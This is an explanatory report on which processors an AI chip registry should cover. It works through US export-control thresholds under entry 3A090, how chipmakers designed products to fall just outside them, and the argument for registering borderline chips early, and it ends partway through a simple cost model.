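# Which chips should an AI chip registry cover?

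## What an AI chip registry is and why some chips are hard to classify

An AI chip registry is a record that a government or an international body keeps of individual AI chips, their owners and their transfers. AI chips are processors suited to the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models, and the best known is Nvidia's H100. A registry is meant to show who has enough of them to train a high-risk model, meaning one capable of severe harm. It needs a scope definition, which is the rule for which chips owners must register. The rule should clearly include an H100 in a data centre and exclude the chip in a washing machine. A high-end gaming card is harder to classify because it can do much the same arithmetic as an H100, though more slowly, and most people buy it to play games.

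### Why governments might track chips

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are hard for any authority to track. *OHGOOD* (Jones, 2024), a proposal for an international chip registry, notes that anyone can download Common Crawl, a collection of 250 billion web pages, and that scientific journals publish the key algorithmic advances. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) observes that large-scale training often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. A seller can also withhold a chip, unlike an idea that has already been published.

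Few firms design or make AI chips. *The AI regulator's toolbox* puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes 90% of the best chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. A registry could therefore start with the records of a handful of companies.

Governments have different reasons to want a chip registry, and the reason affects which chips matter. In the United States, the pressing concern is smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. The original version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. It used existing export classifications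 to define which chips it covered. In November 2026, Congress was negotiating over adding a later version to the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

Other proposals concern the training itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry as part of a system that could halt dangerous training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips, modelled on the nuclear one. While an anti-smuggling registry can be limited to chips that export law already restricts, a registry aimed at dangerous training has to consider every chip that could contribute, including those that anyone may legally export.

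### What a registry records

Under Jones's proposal, the registry would track each chip throughout its life. The manufacturer would give the chip a unique identifier and report that identifier to the registry, along with details of the chip. Most makers of AI chips already issue serial numbers. Jones would prefer identifiers that are hard to remove or forge, perhaps using a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, but would start tracking chips without them.

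When the chip is sold, the buyer has to confirm the transfer. Otherwise a seller could claim to have passed on chips that are still in its own data centre. Jones suggests a deadline of about seven days, with checks to identify the real owners behind any shell company. The registry also needs to record rentals, because AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, so the owner of a chip is often not the company training a model on it. The last entry records that a chip has been destroyed, damaged beyond use, lost or stolen.

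A treaty could set stricter terms. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require at least 14 days' notice before any transfer. It would also count broken chips as working until the treaty's own body had arranged for their destruction to be certified.

Jones also gives chips a way out of the system. When one passes to a low-risk owner, the registry notes the sale, keeps something like the retailer's order number, and stops following the chip. Three things would decide who is low-risk:

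- the type of chip (one costing $40,000 or more stays in)
- the quantity (thousands of consumer cards might stay in)
- what the seller knows about the buyer, such as unusual payment methods or recent bulk purchases of server parts

So a chip can meet the scope definition when it leaves the factory and drop out of tracking when an individual buys it for a home computer, but only after someone records the sale.

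Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, already has a rough unofficial version of such a registry. Its open database, *AI chip owners*, estimates how much computing capacity various organisations own. A registry would instead record particular chips.

### How to measure a chip

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by the FLOP it can do per second. At its peak, an H100 can do about 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers.

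US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP at 8 bits is almost the same.

Analysts compare large stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

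All these figures come from specification sheets, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ. Training performance also depends on how fast a chip can access its memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips, so two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently in training. This difference matters most for hardware not designed for data centres.

A cluster is a set of chips housed together or networked so that they can work on one task. Sastry and colleagues count even chips in different places as a cluster if they can act as a single system.

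### Jones's definition, clause by clause

Jones considers a chip in scope if it could "feasibly be used as a significant part of training" a "high-risk" model. Both quoted phrases are open to interpretation. He expects most cases to be obvious but some to be unclear, and calls for further work on more precise wording.

The first ambiguous term is "feasibly". Almost any processor can do the arithmetic of training if its owner accepts enough delay and expense. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses Plan A, a US–Chinese deal on AI proposed by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. According to Plan A, training one leading model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. That is conceivable in principle, but no one could do it in secret. A regulator who reads "feasibly" as "physically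 possible" would have to register phones. Reading it as "at a price that a determined state would pay" gives a much shorter list, and "at a price that a company would pay" gives a shorter one still.

"Significant part" is the hardest clause to apply because it describes a quantity of chips, while a registry has to classify chips by model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A single H100 running at its peak rate would need about 320 years to do that much computation. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 1,170 H100s, and more in practice, since real training runs fall well short of the peak rate. One H100 would therefore do less than a thousandth of the computation, so the clause, read literally, would exclude a chip that everyone agrees to include. The clause works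 only with an unstated assumption about how many chips of the same type one owner could gather, and that assumption determines whether a gaming card that sells in the millions is covered.

"Training" seems to leave out inference, which is running a finished model, but the two now overlap. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers train leading models. In it, the model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and learns from their scores. A chip built for inference can therefore do a good share of a training run. The clause is also unclear about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which takes far less compute. In a comment under the proposal, Jones called catastrophic misuse through fine-tuning "fairly plausible" and doubted that compute governance would deal with it well.

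The last clause, "high-risk", refers to models that mostly do not exist yet when the chip leaves the factory. Regulators therefore use training compute as a proxy, but a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more of them, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given capability requires, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Changing the threshold tenfold also changes the number of chips that make up a "significant part" tenfold. Some dangerous models may never come near any such threshold, and Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example.

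### The borderline chips

A borderline chip is one for which it is unclear whether it could supply a significant part of such training. There are six main kinds:

- Gaming cards, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090. Some AI practitioners use them for AI work.
- Workstation cards, such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which engineers and film studios buy for design and rendering. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, against 80 for the H100.
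- Older data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's A100. It was Nvidia's leading AI chip until late 2022, and many are probably still at work.
- Inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, whose designers had the running of finished models in mind.
- General processors with matrix units, such as Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server chips. The matrix unit speeds up AI arithmetic, but it is one part of a processor that mostly runs ordinary software.
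- Chips built for cars, such as Nvidia's DRIVE Thor, which does the computing for self-driving systems.

Anyone who counts AI chips has to decide whether to include these hard-to-classify ones. Epoch AI includes the A100 and Inferentia in its sales estimates and leaves out gaming cards and car chips. It rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia data-centre chip, down to zero because little information exists, although one analyst had forecast $2 to 3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. That is a reasonable shortcut for estimating the world's total computing power, but if a registry left out the L40, buyers who wanted to avoid registration could collect that chip instead.

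A registry could also decide which chips to cover by what the maker sells them for. The Senate Banking Committee's *GAIN AI bill text* exempts any advanced chip "not designed or marketed for data centers". This test is quick to apply and spares gamers entirely, but it depends partly on the maker's own marketing and doesn't account for what a buyer could do with ten thousand exempt chips.

New designs make chips even harder to classify. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes several that are advancing, including processors that rely on fast on-chip memory, processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, and chips with fixed-purpose circuits. Each has its own bottleneck, so a definition that fits Nvidia's current products may fit these badly.

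### Two ways for a definition to fail

In law, a rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that it should cover. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, says that any legal definition should avoid both faults. Over-inclusion conflicts with the principle of proportionality, under which a law should go no further than its aims require, and under-inclusion makes a law less effective. A registry would be over-inclusive if it tracked one student's gaming card for years, and under-inclusive if it overlooked a warehouse of second-hand A100s. A single rule can have both faults. For example, a price cut-off could cover an expensive rendering card but miss thousands of cheap older chips.

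Schuett also says a definition should be precise, so that people can tell whether it applies to them, practicable, so that they can find out with little effort from information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical change. These requirements conflict for a chip registry. Jones's wording is flexible and stays close to the registry's purpose, but a retailer could not use it to tell whether a particular product is covered. A TPP threshold is easy to apply but goes out of date as the technology changes.

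Schuett thinks lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define the scope of a law. Instead, he thinks they should start from a specific risk and regulate its main causes. For a chip registry, this approach supports Jones's starting point, the training of high-risk models, but leaves open which measurable property of the hardware should be used as a proxy for that training.

Proposals for handling borderline chips take three approaches. The first is to register them now and remove those that turn out not to matter, since, as Jones argues, deleting an entry is easier than finding a chip that nobody recorded. The second is to start with a short list of plainly relevant chips so that governments and companies will agree to a registry. The third is to register clusters instead of sorting chips by type, so that the duty to register depends on how much computing power someone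 has assembled.

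## How US export law defines an AI chip, and how chipmakers designed around it

A registry could start from the definition of an advanced AI chip that has been in US export law since October 2022. It is entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, which lists goods that exporters may need a licence to ship abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, wrote it to keep the most powerful chips out of China. Nvidia wanted to keep selling there, so it designed chips that fell just outside each version of the definition. Those chips are the best available evidence of how well a scope definition works when someone has a reason to get around it.

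### The 2022 version: fast chips with fast links

BIS published the first version on 7 October 2022. It followed notices in late August that restricted exports by Nvidia and AMD, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's client alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

A chip came under 3A090 only if it met two conditions. Its total processing performance (TPP), as BIS now calls it, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions but not traffic to ordinary memory.

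The link condition made sense because a chip with slow links is less useful in a big training cluster. The thresholds also fitted Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992 and link speeds of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the links between chips. The A800, which Nvidia announced within about a month, was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals, and the H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold. Slower links hardly matter for work that fits on one chip, and engineers can partly work around them on jobs that need many chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

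The 2022 version also missed gaming cards, without Nvidia having to redesign them. The GeForce RTX 4090, which went on sale that same month, has a TPP of about 5,285, high enough to be included in a definition based only on arithmetic. It was left out because it has none of Nvidia's fast links and exchanges data through a standard slot at about 64 gigabytes per second.

Companies complained instead that the text was hard to apply. It had separate sub-paragraphs for different kinds of arithmetic unit, including analogue ones, and another for chips that combined them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to 43 sets of public comments on the 2022 rules. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rules, and that smaller firms would either break them unknowingly or stop legitimate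 sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that only specialists could understand the rules, but it rewrote 3A090, partly to simplify the calculations.

### The 2023 version: speed, density and marketing

The October 2023 rule dropped the link condition altogether. In its place BIS put performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The definition now has two tiers for processors, each with two routes in:

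| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | At least 2,400 and below 4,800 | At least 1.6 and below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | At least 3.2 and below 5.92 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives these thresholds. BIS has since changed which sales need a licence. The summary of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, lists new controls on data centres, destinations and chip factories, but no change to the thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the data-centre control still relies on 3A090 to identify the chips it covers.

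If the law covered only chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a buyer could get the same total from several smaller chips, each below the limit. The density test addresses this by also covering small chips that are as advanced as big ones. Under a.2, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls into the top tier if its density (TPP divided by area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. The area counts only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all leading chips.

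The other addition concerns the chip's intended use. A note to 3A090 excludes any chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and has a TPP below 4,800. 3A090 therefore doesn't cover a gaming card below that limit, whatever its performance density. It does cover a gaming card at or above the limit, but the exporter can use the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which requires advance notice to BIS instead of a full licence application. Data-centre chips in the lower tier qualify for the same exception, but those in the top tier qualify for neither the exclusion nor the exception.

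Because the test's wording is "designed or marketed", a chip that Nvidia designed for games but advertised to data centres would lose the exclusion. However, the evidence comes mostly from the seller. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which BIS has since rescinded, required exporters to file information at least 25 days before shipping under the exception, including the chip's TPP, density and memory bandwidth, and a datasheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed it.

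A final paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added this paragraph in December 2024. It applies to memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. It excludes memory already packaged with a processor, so an AI chip's memory bandwidth does not affect whether the chip falls under 3A090.

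### Calculating TPP and density for three chips

The legal formula for TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can do per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. Datasheets count each step as two operations, so TPP is the datasheet speed times the bit length.

The version of the H100 that plugs into Nvidia's server boards has a TPP of 15,824. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. It qualifies for the top tier under a.1, with more than three times the required TPP, and would also qualify under a.2.

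Two easy mistakes can each double the calculated TPP. The first is to multiply the datasheet speed by the 2 in the formula, since the datasheet speed already includes that factor. The second is to use a speed that assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Nvidia's headline 16-bit speed for the H100, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, assumes sparsity and is double the 989 trillion that the rule uses. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

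The H20, which Nvidia made for China, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368 and, on a die of the same size as the H100's, its density is 2.9. It falls outside all four paragraphs:

- a.1 requires a TPP of 4,800.
- a.2 requires a density of 5.92.
- b.1 requires a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 32 short.
- b.2 requires a density of 3.2.

The RTX 4090 does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. Its die is 609 square millimetres, so its density is 8.7. Nvidia sells the card to gamers, but it falls under a.1 because the exclusion for chips outside data centres stops at a TPP of 4,800. An exporter therefore has to notify BIS before sending one to China. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the need for permission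 to export some consumer cards among the burdens that the 2023 rule added for US firms.

Officials can classify most AI chips without testing them, because the rule uses the highest speed the maker claims. That would suit a registry, which would have to handle many more sales than an export office does. Die area is harder to find because makers do not always publish it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, could not calculate the density of some chips in its survey for that reason.

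### How Nvidia fitted its chips to the limits

The table applies both versions of 3A090 to Nvidia's main chips and the ones it altered for China. "Out" means the chip fell outside the definition, or would have if it had existed at the time.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | In | In |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Out | In |
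| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | In | In |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Out | In |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Out | Out |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 64 | Out | Out |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 64 | Out | Out |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | Out | In (notice only) |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 64 | Out | Out |

Removing the link condition brought the A800 and H800 back inside the definition. Nvidia then had to cut arithmetic speed, and the thresholds left it little room. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 escapes b.1 only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Current machines cannot print a single die much larger than about 860 square millimetres. To stay outside the definition, a single-die data-centre chip therefore needs a TPP below 2,400 and, if its TPP is above 1,600, a density below 3.2.

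The H20 falls just under 3A090's limits on speed and density. Nvidia started from the H100 design and disabled many of the cores, which cut the arithmetic speed to about 15% of the H100's. The disabled parts still count as die area, so density fell along with speed. Nvidia kept or improved the features that 3A090 did not measure. The H20 has the H100's 900-gigabyte-per-second links, which the 2022 version would have counted. It has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and reads it at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35.

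The resulting chip is much worse than an H100 at the heavy arithmetic of ordinary training but very good at inference, which is often limited by memory bandwidth. This matters for a registry too, because reinforcement learning now adds so much inference to training. In January 2026, BIS began using memory bandwidth to decide which licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 would get case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), but not to decide which chips fall under 3A090.

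Nvidia's two smaller data-centre cards stay under other thresholds in the same rule. The L20 has a density of 3.14, just under the limit of 3.2. The L2 is too small and dense to meet that limit, so Nvidia kept its TPP below 1,600, where the density limit doesn't apply.

Nvidia relied on the marketing test for the RTX 4090 D. It removed about 11% of the RTX 4090's cores, which lowered the TPP from 5,285 to about 4,707. The card's density is still 7.7, so it would fall in the top tier under a.2 if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but as a gaming card it is outside 3A090. Nvidia used the same method in January 2025 for the RTX 5090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,750.

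All five of these chips are within 4% of a limit. CSET notes that Intel used the same approach as Nvidia to make China-specific versions of its Gaudi 2, Gaudi 3 and Data Center GPU Max chips.

Chipmakers would probably do less to design around a registry's threshold than they did around export limits. A chip just under an export limit could be sold in a huge market that was closed to the chip just above it, and those sales easily paid for a separate product. A duty to register closes no market, and few ordinary buyers would accept a slower chip to avoid some paperwork. A buyer with something to hide might, but could choose only among the chips on sale. The larger risk is that a registry that copied 3A090 would also exempt the chips Nvidia has already designed to fall outside it, so an owner could fill a data centre with H20s and have nothing to register.

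### Server processors that crossed the line

3A090 misses some redesigned chips, but it is also over-inclusive. CSET used datasheets and news articles to work out which of more than 900 AI chip products the rule covered, and found that they included some CPUs, or general-purpose processors. Three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 appeared to need a full licence for export to China. Another 13, all from Intel's Xeon line for data centres, appeared to need only the expedited process.

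BIS probably did not mean to include CPUs. A note to 3A090 lists many types of chip it covers, from graphics processors to "vision processors" and "text processors", but not CPUs. BIS did mention CPUs in a separate, weaker control that it updated at the same time. CSET infers that BIS either wanted to leave CPUs out of 3A090 or did not expect any to reach the threshold for years. But the list is not exhaustive, so a CPU that meets the threshold is covered whatever BIS intended.

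Some of the 17 products are better examples than others of chips the rule covers by accident. Tesla built the D1 to train the models for its self-driving software, so its inclusion seems intended. Tachyum is a start-up that has repeatedly postponed its Prodigy chips. The Xeons are the clearest example, since companies buy them by the million to run databases and websites, and they crossed the threshold because Intel had added matrix units.

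Exempting CPUs as a category could also exempt chips built solely for training. CSET's analysis counts the D1, which is one such chip, as a CPU because of how its cores work, so an exemption that used the same definition would cover it.

Even deciding whether a particular Xeon is covered is hard, because CPU makers rarely publish a figure for trillions of operations per second. CSET had to calculate it by multiplying the operations each core can do per clock cycle, the number of cores, and the clock speed. The operations per cycle depend on which of the chip's instruction sets one assumes. A CPU also has a base clock speed that it can sustain and a higher "boost" speed for when power and cooling allow, and BIS had not said which to use. CSET used the all-core boost speed where Intel gave one.

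Whether the rule covers a chip can depend on which clock speed is used to calculate its TPP. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. With all cores at their boost speed of 2.9 gigahertz, it performs about 380 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 3,040. Its two dies total roughly 1,500 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.0 and b.1 covers it. At the base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its performance density about 1.3, so no paragraph covers it.

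CSET's figures cover Xeons only up to the fifth generation, so a count today would be higher. Intel's Xeon 6980P, a server CPU with 128 cores, has the same kind of matrix unit. By CSET's method, its TPP is about 6,700, which would put it in the top tier with the H100. At its base speed, its TPP is about 4,200, so it would need only the expedited process.

These numbers also overstate CPU performance. A theoretical peak assumes that all the data is already inside the core when it is needed, and CSET says that real performance will most likely fall short. The 8592+ has a higher TPP than the H20, so 3A090 covered the server processor but not the AI chip, even though the 8592+ reads its memory at less than a tenth of the H20's speed. As far as CSET knew, people were using CPUs mainly to run existing models, not to train new ones. Alibaba Cloud advertised fifth-generation Xeons for running models,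 and the South Korean company Naver was moving some AI applications from Nvidia's chips to Xeons.

Export regulators still have a reason to hesitate before exempting CPUs, because every model that runs on a Xeon frees an AI chip for training. CSET weighs this against the cost to US firms, noting that Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. It also expects that Intel and AMD could quickly make versions for China with the matrix unit disabled. Intel had already disabled a similar feature in a 2021 desktop processor, first in software and then permanently in the hardware.

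The argument that Xeons free up AI chips is weaker for a registry. The registry would already list the freed AI chips, and the Xeon entries would mostly describe web servers. Including Xeons would add a very large number of records but little information about training.

Chip factories face a related difficulty because a design may not have a datasheet yet. When CSET was writing, BIS told factories to look more closely at any design with both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. CPUs rarely have that kind of memory, so that check tended not to flag them. Since January 2025, BIS has instead required factories to presume that an advanced logic chip is in the top tier unless an approved party vouches for it or its transistor count is low enough.

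### Can a definition separate gaming cards from data-centre chips?

The marketing test drew criticism soon after BIS adopted it. When BIS asked the public how well its definition of a data-centre chip worked, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald replied in CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) that telling data-centre chips from consumer ones is "to some extent intractable".

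BIS wants to keep China from developing military planning tools, surveillance systems and new weapons, among other things. Some of these require large general models, which at the time took thousands to tens of thousands of restricted chips to train at a reasonable cost. But Fist and Grunewald point out that leading specialised models, for tasks such as predicting protein sequences or steering robots, took only tens to hundreds. A developer could train models like these fairly cheaply on gaming cards. If such models are dangerous, a rule that exempts gaming cards misses some of the hardware that matters, however carefully BIS words the exemption.

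Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, take a more favourable view of 3A090. They accept that technical thresholds are always imperfect but think the October 2023 version "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips". As evidence, they note that Chinese companies could legally buy chips like the H800 before the change, and that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds afterwards.

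Smuggling is decent evidence that the thresholds separated the best training chips from the rest. Smugglers charge extra and buyers risk losing the goods, so people pay for smuggled H100s only if the legal chips are a poor substitute. This does not show that the other chips were useless, and legal workarounds continued. Nvidia sold the H20 to Chinese customers in large numbers until the US government required a licence for it in April 2025. Smuggling is also little evidence about small specialised models, because someone who can train one on gaming cards doesn't need smuggled chips.

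The two views are mostly compatible because they concern different sets of models. Aarne and Petrie focus on the most powerful models, which they expect to be the main source of international security risk. Fist and Grunewald include any model that helps with the capabilities on BIS's list. Designers of a registry aimed at high-risk models need to decide which models count as high-risk before they adopt either conclusion. If "high-risk" means the largest training runs, as the usual compute thresholds imply, 3A090 is a good starting point, though it is known to miss the H20. If it includes a specialised biology model trained on a hundred chips, any per-chip threshold low enough to cover the chips used to train it would also cover gaming cards.

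Aarne and Petrie say that Nvidia's best gaming cards are "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its best data-centre chips, and arguably better value. They would still exempt consumer cards, provided that governments stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Nothing in 3A090 could enforce that condition, because it classifies each chip individually, so a single RTX 4090 D gets the same classification as ten thousand held by one buyer.

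## The case for registering borderline chips and removing them later

The case for a broad registry is that wrongly including a chip is easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out. An official can delete an unnecessary entry, but someone has to find an omitted chip after it has passed through several owners. Jones makes this argument in a single sentence, and other writers supply most of the evidence for it.

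Losing track of chips is one way governments could become unable to restrain AI development later, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett rates this loss as "difficult" to reverse, on a scale from "reversible" to "almost impossible", and judges that new chips are considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett recommends acting early instead of waiting for a clear warning.

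### What the factory knows and what each sale loses

When a chip leaves the factory, its maker already has the serial number, the design and the first buyer's name on file, so registering a whole batch can be as simple as sending that file to the registry. Few companies would have to do this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. Including borderline chips would add many entries but few new companies, since Nvidia alone designs gaming cards, workstation cards, older data-centre chips and car chips.

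A first registry entry needs only a serial number and a buyer's name. The chip industry's dispute over feasibility is about checking where a chip is after export. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

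Information gets lost as the chip is sold on. For most gaming cards, Nvidia sells the processor to another company, such as Asus, which builds the card and gives it a separate serial number. The card then goes to a distributor, a shop and a customer, who may sell it for cash a few years later. Each company usually knows only who it bought from and who it sold to. An investigator who starts late has to ask each of them in turn, and one missing record can end the search. If each sale left a usable record 80% of the time (an invented figure), the investigator could trace 64% of the cards after two sales and 41% after four.

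Smuggling investigators already have this problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trail through many countries and companies that the understaffed US export agency finds almost impossible to follow. Gaming cards may be easier to trace, because most of their owners have no reason to cover their tracks as smugglers do. A government could also order people to register the chips they already have, but only experience with other goods can show how many would comply.

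Searching for the hardware is not much easier. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so a state could hide a cluster of that size among ordinary computers. The search also gets harder each year as chips do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

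### Why audits need a list

Registering a chip early also makes it possible to hold someone responsible if it goes missing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a chain of custody that starts at the factory. If chips go missing, the most recent holder would be held responsible. Belfield expects this to give every company in the chain a strong reason to watch for theft and fraud. The system can't work for chips that were never registered, because they have no recorded holder.

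A registry also gives inspectors a list to sample from at random. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because anyone training a leading model needs a lot of chips. Aarne and Petrie give a formula for catching tampered chips at the factory, which also works for audits. If inspectors check one registered chip in every thousand and an owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one moved chip. For 5,000 moved chips the chance is more than 99%, but it would be zero if those chips had never been registered.

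### A low threshold and a census for data-centre chips

Aarne and Petrie apply similar reasoning to data-centre chips. They write about the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a tamper-resistant device attached to an AI chip that can prove what the chip is doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Even if every new data-centre chip had one, millions of older chips would not. They want owners to register those older chips, and think the performance threshold could be "comparatively low". Managing the registry would cost little, and it would be much easier to extend oversight to the weaker chips later if they proved more dangerous than expected.

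Registration would put few demands on the owner. Inspectors would visit at random to check that the owner still had the chip and had not made it part of a powerful unregistered cluster. Governments could reserve stricter measures for chips that turned out to need them.

Registering chips already in use would require a census, which Aarne and Petrie would base on chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registries. They expect very high coverage with relatively little effort, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of these chips in a limited number of large data centres. Export rules already require many of these companies to keep records.

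The US government may soon have a record of exported chips, but it would be a poor basis for a full census. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the Chip Security Act, keeps the original bill's power to record exported chips but imposes nothing on chips inside the United States, where, by Barnett's account, most AI chips are. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence bill in November, and on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills.

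Even very high coverage could leave a dangerous number of chips unrecorded. If a census found 99% of a million H100s, the missing 10,000 could reach the European Union's 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold in about 12 days at their peak rate. Aarne and Petrie accept that a census could not rule out a secret government data centre, particularly since a government can pressure companies to falsify their records. They hope to reduce unrecorded computing power to a level comparable with other untracked sources, such as gaming cards, which they would mostly exempt.

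The census proposal also weakens the argument for hurrying. If a few companies hold most data-centre chips, a government could ask them for a list next year instead of this year and lose very little. Waiting becomes a problem when the chips start to spread. Jones expects large owners to sell rather than destroy their old chips when they upgrade, and Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. The older data-centre chips are therefore the most urgent to register, because their owners are about to sell them.

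### When registering now is worth the cost

A simple model shows when the argument holds. It uses five quantities:

- *r* is the cost of registering one chip now.
- *p* is the chance that this class of chip turns out to matter.
- *f* is the share of unregistered chips that officials could still trace later.
- *s* is the cost of tracing one chip.
- *h* is the average harm from each chip that they cannot trace.

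Registering now costs *r* whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the class never matters. If it does matter, officials pay *s* for each chip they can trace, and society suffers *h* for each of the others. Registering now is therefore cheaper if:

*r* < *p* × (*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *h*)

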